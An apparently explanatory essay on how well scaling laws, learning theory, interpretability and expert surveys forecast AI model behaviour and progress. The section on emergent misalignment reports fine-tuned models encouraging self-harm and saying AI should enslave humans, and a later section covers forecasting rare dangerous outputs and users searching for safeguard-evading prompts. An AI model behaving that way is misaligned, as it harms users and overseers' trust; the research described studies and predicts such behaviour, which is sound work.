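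The second of the three ways became the most popular, but *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can give wrong answers even on perfect data. The method fits a parabola to the losses of networks trained with the same computing power and takes the lowest point as the best size. The true curve is lopsided whenever the exponents for size and data differ, so the parabola's lowest point slightly misses the true one. On Meta's published data for Llama 3, the method's estimate of the best amount of training data was about 60 percent higher than that of a direct fit. Following that estimate at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model would waste 6.5 percent of the computing power, worth about $1.4 million.

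Getting the amount of training data wrong by 60 percent wastes little compute because loss changes slowly near the best split between model size and data. This also helps explain why such errors persisted. A formula can predict the next network's loss quite accurately and still be a poor guide to which network to build, much as the economists Lucas criticized could forecast the next few quarters but could not evaluate a new policy.

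The best-known forecast of this kind is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller networks trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It used this curve to make the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the prediction was accurate. OpenAI had trained the smaller networks by the same methods, which kept most of the relevant causes constant. But it did not publish GPT-4's size or computing power, so outsiders cannot check the calculation.

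### From loss to what a model can do

People use language models to add numbers, write programs or answer medical questions, but the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 95 percent has an average loss only ln(0.95/0.05)/1,000, or 0.003, lower than an otherwise identical model that gives it 5 percent. That is about a ninth of the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, so two models could have almost the same loss even if only one of them can add.

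In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, a model gets each token right with probability p, and only a completely correct answer counts. The model then succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

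| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a completely correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The left column could increase steadily with scale while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, in a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

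This explains many of the jumps, but it does not make the scores easy to forecast. Someone who expects p to be 90 percent will forecast a score of 35 percent, but if p turns out to be 92 percent, the score will be 43 percent. It also does not explain every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

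In a 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues described a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests. A model's score depends on whether it gives the right option a higher probability than each wrong one. As models improve, the probabilities of the wrong options change too, and the loss contains no information about those particular options.

Some task scores follow a trend. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, and was roughly right for all but the easiest problems. But on a task that asks whether a bet was wise, regardless of its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did much better. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed existing data and found that performance scaled predictably in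 only 39 percent of cases. Apparently minor changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the pattern completely.

### Forecasting task scores without a simple formula

The usual way to forecast a task score is to fit an S-shaped curve that relates it to the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which Lourie also co-wrote, replaces this curve with a neural network. The network was trained on the records of 144 training runs for language models of up to a billion parameters. From the first fifth of a new run, it forecasts the model's scores on 66 tasks for the rest of the run. It receives the model's past scores and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, so it can use details that are lost in the average.

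The network's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curves, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curves the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. The network's 80 percent ranges contained 77.6 percent of the outcomes, so it was also fairly well calibrated. On language models of other designs and sizes, the S-shaped curves had about four times as much error as on models like those in the training data, and the network remained more accurate.

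A simpler version of the network, which received past scores but no information about loss, also beat the S-shaped curves on nine of the ten main benchmarks that Hu and colleagues report. A model's earlier scores on a task were therefore a better guide than its average loss, even when the loss was known perfectly.

These results do not show that developers can predict what a much larger model will do before they train it. The network needs data from the first fifth of the run, and by then an ability may already have begun to appear. The simplest baseline it was compared with always predicted the task's average score in the training data, which is probably easier to beat than a forecast that repeats the most recent score.

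In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) kept a formula but made it far more flexible, so that its curve can bend several times, and can rise and fall again, as a developer changes the model's size, the amount of data, the number of training steps or the learning rate. They report considerably more accurate extrapolations than simpler formulas give. But because the formula can bend anywhere, researchers have to locate the bends from the data, and a bend beyond the largest model in the data may leave no sign in the smaller ones, in which case they would need to know its cause to expect it.

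### Explanations of the power law

Several theories offer such a cause. Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that a network learns many separate skills, starting with those needed most often. Suppose the kth skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5. A network that has mastered the first n skills still makes errors on the rest, whose combined frequency is roughly proportional to 1/√n. It therefore has to learn four times as many skills to halve the avoidable loss. The network could acquire each skill suddenly while its average loss declined smoothly, which would explain how predictable loss and unpredictable abilities can occur together. But nobody has a list of the skills and their frequencies, so the exponent can't be calculated from them.

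*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a scaling law from how word frequencies fall between common and rare words, but leaves the values of the exponents to future work. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear.

One theory does give a number. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that earlier words help to predict the next one, but that the connection weakens with distance. If its strength at a distance of n tokens is proportional to n^−β, a network can detect it only when it exceeds the random noise in the training text. With P tokens of text, that noise is proportional to 1/√P. The network can therefore use context up to a distance proportional to

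P^(1/(2β)).

Longer context makes the next word easier to predict. If the remaining uncertainty falls towards its minimum in proportion to n^−γ, the avoidable loss falls with the amount of text as

P^(−γ/(2β)).

For a collection of simple children's stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should let the network use context about 3.7 times longer and reduce the avoidable loss by 35 percent. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141 and the predicted reduction is 28 percent. When the researchers trained networks on different amounts of each text, the losses fell at close to the predicted rates.

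This is almost a prediction in advance. The value of β came from counting words, but γ was estimated from the losses of networks that had already been trained, because counting every long sequence of words was impractical. The estimates of γ agreed across several network designs and with a method that uses no neural network, so γ seems to be a property of the text.

Like Newton's theory, this one includes conditions under which its simple law should fail. The curve should flatten when the useful context becomes longer than the network can take in, and the exponent should not apply to shallow networks, which learn too slowly from the context they have. Cagnetta and colleagues also suggest that some undiscovered design might improve faster with data than the formula allows.

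Their tests used small networks and context of a few dozen tokens. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time, and nobody has shown that the theory holds at that scale. It also covers only the effect of more text. Other theories cover network size and computing power, and some of them derive power laws from quite different causes. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which networks followed a power law even though the data contained none, so a straight line on a graph of losses is not enough to tell which explanation is right or how far the line will continue.

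## What knowledge of neural networks has predicted about their behaviour

A scaling law forecasts a network's average loss without explaining how the network works. Researchers can inspect a neural network far more thoroughly than a seismologist can inspect a fault, so they might hope to improve on such forecasts. They have predicted several properties of training before anyone observed them, but have had less success predicting a trained model's outputs and actions.

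### Complete access to a complex system

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what defines a neural network and its training. There is an architecture, which is an arrangement of simple mathematical operations. There are also the data, an objective such as a low loss, and a learning rule. The usual learning rule is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss:

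new value = old value − η × slope of the loss

Here η is the learning rate. Researchers know all of this exactly, and no hidden process affects the network. They can also record every parameter and every activation, the numbers a network calculates while it processes an input.

Anyone with a copy of the network can therefore find out what it will do with any single input by running it. But people usually want to know how a model will respond to inputs nobody has tried, or what a model will be like before anybody trains it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody can try them all. To make a useful forecast, people need a description of the network much shorter than the full list of its parameters.

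Simon and colleagues argue that nothing is hidden, so the obstacle to such a description is complexity. They think a theory is emerging that predicts averages over many parameters and examples, much as physicists relate the pressure of a gas to its temperature without following each molecule. They admit that developers still make little use of theory in their daily work.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* is a sceptical reply on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They think researchers understand neural networks at the wrong level. Quantum physics governs every atom in a car's differential, but it doesn't help anyone understand how the gears let two wheels turn at different speeds. They contrast today's networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could say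 what every number in it meant and predict with some confidence what changing one would do.

Simon and colleagues accept that there are several levels. They compare their own theory to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the working parts of a trained network, and they call it "largely a qualitative science". They also argue that a theory of one small part can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. The best way to judge this argument is by what such theories have predicted.

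### The edge of stability

Suppose a network has a single parameter, x, measured from its best value, and that the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature a:

loss = ½ax²

The slope is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

new x = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

After t steps, x is (1 − ηa)ᵗ times its starting value. It shrinks towards zero only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which requires a to be less than 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots the bottom of the bowl and lands further up the other side. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the limit is 20.

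| Curvature | Each step multiplies x by | Distance from the best value after 10 steps, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 2.6 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 58 |

The curvature of a real network's loss varies with direction. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, determines whether training is stable.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while they trained networks on all of the data at every step. It rose until it reached 2/η. The parameters then began to swing back and forth by growing amounts, as the calculation implies. But the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss kept falling over long periods, although it sometimes rose from one step to the next. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the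 sharpness rose again until it reached the new limit.

The calculation for a bowl was much older than these experiments, so it predicted in advance where the swings would start, but not what happened afterwards. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues had conjectured in 2020 that the sharpness would rise and then level off, but had not tested this by training on all the data at once.

The explanation came after the observation. Real loss surfaces are not perfect bowls, and wide swings push the parameters towards flatter regions. The sharpness then falls below the limit, the swings die down, and the sharpness starts to rise again. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) turns this explanation into equations that accurately predict the average path of training over long periods. The equations are practical to solve only for small networks and datasets, and become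 less accurate at high learning rates.

These results apply only indirectly to commercial models, because developers almost always estimate the slope from small random batches of data. The learning rate and batch size still affect the sharpness, but it does not settle at a fixed value.

### Transferring settings from small networks to large ones

A developer can't afford to train a large model many times to find its best learning rate, and the best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. Theorists worked out how to convert the small model's best rate into the large model's by studying how networks behave as their width approaches infinity.

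Each neuron adds up n terms, where n is the width of the layer below and each term is a weight multiplied by an activation. Before training, the weights are random and the terms partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √n. During training, the changes to the weights line up with the activations, so their effects add up in proportion to n. With Adam, a common version of gradient descent, each step changes a weight by roughly η, and the sum therefore changes by roughly

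n × η × typical activation.

To keep this the same in a wider network, the developer has to divide η by the increase in width. If 0.01 works best at a width of 256, a width of 8,192 needs about 0.0003. The full theory gives separate rules for different kinds of layer and for the starting weights.

In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang and colleagues tuned a network with 40 million parameters, then converted its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger network outperformed the published results for OpenAI's GPT-3 model of the same size. The theory came before the large training run, and developers could use it to save money.

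Simon and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't fully explain its own success. It describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't establish how quickly the best settings stop changing as real networks get wider. It also predicts which learning rate to use, which is much narrower than predicting what the trained model will do.

### Circuits and sudden learning

Networks sometimes acquire an ability suddenly, and interpretability researchers have looked for the parts responsible, which they call circuits. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic found one in small language models. If "Dr Okafor" appears early in a text and "Dr" appears again later, this circuit raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. It needs two components in successive layers. One marks each token with the token before it, and the other, called an induction head, finds what followed the earlier "Dr" and copies it.

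Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models suddenly get better at using earlier text to predict later text. A one-layer network cannot form this circuit, and it showed no sudden improvement. When they changed the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer networks also improved suddenly, and networks with more layers improved earlier than before. Knowing the circuit therefore let them predict which designs would improve suddenly. For the largest models, their only evidence was that the heads formed at the same time as the improvement.

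Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a stranger case in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It soon memorised the sums in its training data but failed on all others, until thousands of steps later it began to get those right as well. They found that the trained network turns numbers into rotations. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c the score

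cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one hour still scores 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for about five different values of k, and the correct answer stands out.

This circuit had been growing gradually long before the network's answers improved. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had already studied the finished network, and they could not predict when the improvement would come.

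Researchers can predict the timing in simpler cases. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a model in which the strength of each skill is the product of two numbers, one in each layer. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other, so learning is slow at first and then speeds up. If a skill starts at a thousandth of its final strength and comes up with frequency f, then

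share learned at time t = 1/(1 + 999e^(−2ft)).

Some models use a skill's frequency to predict when a network will learn it. In one such model, a skill with a frequency of 1 is 90 percent learned by time 4.6, when a skill half as common is less than 10 percent learned. Researchers fitted a model of this kind to the first skill that a two-layer network learned, and it closely matched when the network learned the others. But the researchers had invented the skills and set their frequencies, and nobody has a list of skills and their frequencies for ordinary language.

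In larger models, researchers can sometimes predict the effect of changing a circuit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activations that stood for Texas, replaced them with ones for California, and got "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They had expected the model to write rhyming verse one word at a time, but found that it selected the rhyming word before starting the line. They estimated that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

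If Anyone Builds It describes a similar success with an error common in 2024, when models claimed that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce found that the question activated parts of a model associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Suppressing those parts produced the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the result, but If Anyone Builds It points out that a comparable fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

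### Predicting errors from the training objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that because language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text, they should make more mistakes when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought not to matter. They made this prediction without looking inside a model.

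Decoding a simple cipher is one such task. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a decoded text is proportional to

P(cipher, given the text) × P(text).

Only the correct text fits the cipher, so how likely a text is in ordinary English should make no difference. But a model whose decoding is slightly uncertain will give other texts some probability too. Suppose the cipher's letters favour "the ship sailed into the part" over "the ship sailed into the port" by 20 to 1, but "port" is 100 times more likely than "part" in that sentence. The odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of "port", and the model gives "part", the correct answer, a probability of about 17 percent.

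McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ordinary sentences and on scrambled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a problem, to train this model to work through problems step by step.

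| Model and task | Correct, probable answers | Correct, improbable answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| GPT-4, decoding a cipher | 51% | 13% |
| o1-preview, decoding a cipher | 92% | 47% |

The o1-preview results are the better test because McCoy and colleagues published their prediction before the model existed. Although o1-preview was trained with a new method, it still did worse when the correct answer was improbable. The predicted effect of task rarity became weaker. GPT-4 had done worse on rare versions of a task, such as a cipher that shifts letters by an unusual number of places. On most of the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on rare and common versions, and a gap appeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder. Even when its accuracy was equal, it sometimes used far more tokens on the rare version.

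Mill would have called this a tendency. Training on text makes a model favour probable answers, and training on reasoning seems to counteract this only in part. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases would be harder than others, not that they would be impossible. Someone who accepted their argument in 2023 could have predicted which ciphers o1-preview would be least accurate on, but not that its accuracy on those would be more than three times GPT-4's. The argument also predicts no difference in accuracy on tasks that a model always gets right.

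### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. A follow-up study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, lists examples of such misbehaviour, including encouraging users to harm themselves, saying that AI should enslave humans, and expressing extreme sexism. Fine-tuning on sequences of numbers with sinister associations had a similar effect.

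In an interview for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) asked Evans whether anyone had predicted the result. He knew of no theory or argument that had. Before publishing, his team had also run a small survey that described the experiment without revealing the result, and respondents did not expect it. This is better evidence of surprise than researchers' memories, since people who already know a result tend to think they would have foreseen it. But the team chose to ask about this experiment because its result had surprised them, so the survey cannot show how often researchers are wrong about fine-tuning in general.

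Researchers soon explained the result by suggesting that a model trained on the writing of many kinds of people may produce sabotaged code most easily by imitating a malicious person, who would give malicious answers to other questions too. One of the original experiments supports this, because the broad misbehaviour did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

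Researchers can now partly predict, before fine-tuning, how it will affect a model's behaviour. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) identified patterns of activation that correspond to traits such as malice and flattery. How strongly a set of training examples matched a pattern predicted how much fine-tuning on them would increase the trait. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, and that fine-tuning shifted the activations for test questions and training examples in much the same directions. But these researchers already knew that narrow training could cause broad misbehaviour, and someone had to discover that before anyone knew which measurements would predict it.

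### Forecasting rare behaviours from small samples

A developer can try to estimate how often a model will misbehave even without understanding the cause. Suppose 1,000 test prompts produce no dangerous answers. The true rate could still be 0.3 percent, because a model with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty. At that rate, a million user prompts would produce about 3,000 dangerous answers.

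In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic describe a way to get more information from a small test. They use the model's token probabilities to estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a given dangerous answer, even if that answer never appears in the test. They then look at the riskiest prompts. If p is the highest probability among n prompts, −ln p tends to shrink by a roughly constant factor (say, 0.75) each time n grows tenfold.

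| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest prompt produces the answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

A developer could measure the first two rows and forecast the other three. Jones and colleagues reported that the method could forecast behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals, across up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

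Seismologists use the Gutenberg–Richter law in much the same way when they estimate the rate of large earthquakes from the rate of small ones. The comparison is limited because some users search for prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and earthquakes involve no such search. The forecast of the model's behaviour assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts and that the model will stay the same.

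Knowledge of a network's internals could in principle improve estimates of how often it produces a rare output. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested this on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). One kind of method fitted a distribution to the network's activations and extrapolated from it. The other searched for inputs that made the rare output likely, then corrected for the bias this introduced. Both were more accurate than random sampling, but the search was more accurate than the extrapolation.

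### Range and training method

Most of the theory concerns networks that learn from fixed examples. Developers now also train their leading models by reinforcement learning, and researchers have fewer predictions to offer about its effects. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a simplified model whose first training data include only a small share, p, of answers with step-by-step working. It proves that the number of rounds of reinforcement learning needed for perfect accuracy grows no faster than in proportion to

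ln((1 − p)/p).

The bound is 4.6 if one answer in 100 shows its working and 9.2 if one in 10,000 does, so making such answers a hundred times rarer only doubles it. The paper also proves that answers get longer at a predictable rate. Developers had already seen answers lengthen during reinforcement learning, so the proof explains a known effect. It does not establish the rate for a commercial model.

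The longest-range forecasts from theory are about training settings. A learning rate tuned on one model can work for another more than a hundred times larger if the developer keeps the same basic design and training method. Forecasts based on circuits are much narrower, usually covering one network and often only one prompt. Researchers have used the training objective to predict which questions a model will answer less accurately, and one of these predictions held for a model with additional training in reasoning. Researchers cannot yet use any of this knowledge to list in advance the new behaviours that a different kind of training will produce.

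## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Governments and investors mostly want to know how capable the best AI systems will be by a given year, rather than how a particular network will behave. An AI researcher might answer from her knowledge of the systems, and a good general forecaster from experience forecasting other things. Someone who knows nothing about AI could extend a line on a graph. People have now made enough forecasts of each kind to check some against what happened.

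### Predictions from the people who build AI

Herbert Simon wrote some of the first AI programs and could explain every step they took. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that people most often put it 15 to 25 years ahead. They also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this conclusion to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts, in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, points out that the study's public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The study therefore does not show whether expertise helps.

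*AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers lack a theory of why neural networks work so well, so their predicted dates for human-level AI may be little better than a layperson's. One reader replied that, by this reasoning, people should have trusted the experts of Simon's time more, since they had a fuller theory of their programs. This is a good reply, because Simon understood his programs completely but could not tell from this how far they were from doing all human work.

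In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He expected neural networks to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

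He was partly right on that narrower claim, since the AI readings in Agarwal's experiment were often better than the radiologists' own. But a forecast about jobs also depends on things that Hinton's knowledge of neural networks did not cover, such as what else radiologists do, what regulators and insurers allow, and whether doctors order more scans when scans become quicker to read. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images.

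### One survey, repeated since 2016

The longest series of expert forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace founded. It asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when there will be an even chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the median answers, including those from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

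| Year of survey | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

If researchers had always put such machines 45 years ahead, their latest answer would have been 2069, so they must have changed their minds about something. The largest change was between their 2022 and 2023 answers, given before and after ChatGPT's release. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether researchers are learning from progress or returning to the old habit of naming a date 15 to 25 years away. The latest answer does fall in that range, and it is close to the result of a much earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), whose respondents put even odds at around 2040 to 2050.

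Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2016, researchers who were asked when machines could do every task gave a median of 2061, while those asked when machines could do every occupation gave 2138. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the two answers cannot both be right. The gap was still 56 years in the latest survey. The same people can also change their answers a great deal in a short time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

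Grace also asked about 32 nearer milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. For the 2016 survey, six milestones had come earlier than the median predicted date and six later, which is about what good forecasters would achieve. For the 2022 survey, nine had come earlier and none later, and eight of those nine fell outside the researchers' 90 percent ranges. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones three months after the survey, though researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

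Alexander suggests that researchers say "about six years" for anything that sounds fairly hard, whatever the year. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, which is halfway between keeping the same date and moving it back by the full six years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 answers were accurate partly by luck. Even in 2022, some respondents gave future dates for things AI had already done, such as beating champions at poker, so probably many of them were not following fields other than their own.

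### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, the most accurate volunteers from Tetlock's earlier tournaments. So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

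| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts gave the outcomes about two and a half times as much probability on average. This is some evidence that knowing the field helped, though weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because all four outcomes came from the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models.

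The experts may also simply have been more optimistic about technology. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on carbon capture. Across all the questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were about equally accurate.

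Individually, neither kind of forecaster beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and perhaps slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but not more accurate than extending the trend. These comparisons cover all 38 questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so they do not show that extending the trend would have beaten the forecasters on the AI questions alone.

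Every month since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

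The miss is less striking than it looks. As a reader pointed out, GPT-5.2's score came from solving five of 15 problems. The four best earlier models had together solved three different problems. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving each problem would solve at least five about one time in six. Still, the experts erred in the same direction as in the tournament three years earlier.

People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, forecast results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their median forecasts.

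| | Best score when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

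On the four tests, the median forecast was off by 10 percentage points on average, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 30. The forecasters showed real skill, but "no change" is an easy baseline to beat when scores are rising fast, and Epoch AI did not test a trend line as an alternative. The starting scores for SWE-bench and FrontierMath come from OpenAI's o3, which appeared while people were still answering. The forecasters did worse on revenue, which depends on customers as well as on models. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

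On a podcast in 2025, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to need one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute extrapolated a straight trend line and projected parity in late 2026. In July 2026 it announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer statistically distinguish several models from superforecasters on its test. Cowen's forecast and the institute's were about right, at least on this test, and neither required knowledge of how the models worked.

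### Extending the trend in task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the trend that AI forecasters use most. Its researchers record how long skilled people take over a set of mostly software tasks, then have AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model they fit a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and k sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is shorter, and would be a quarter of h if k were 1.

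Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the rate depends on where the line begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 295 times |

Two people who extend the same trend using different growth rates can therefore disagree by a factor of more than 20 after two years. Errors in the measured time horizons matter much less. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent, but at the fastest growth rate models make up that difference in about a month.

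The trend in AI models' time horizons has had one fair test. In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently. The best model's horizon was then roughly an hour, so thirteen months' growth would bring it to 3.6 hours at the slower rate and 9.5 at the faster. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. Both rates were too slow, though METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its present tasks. Until it has longer tasks, nobody can check forecasts beyond that length.

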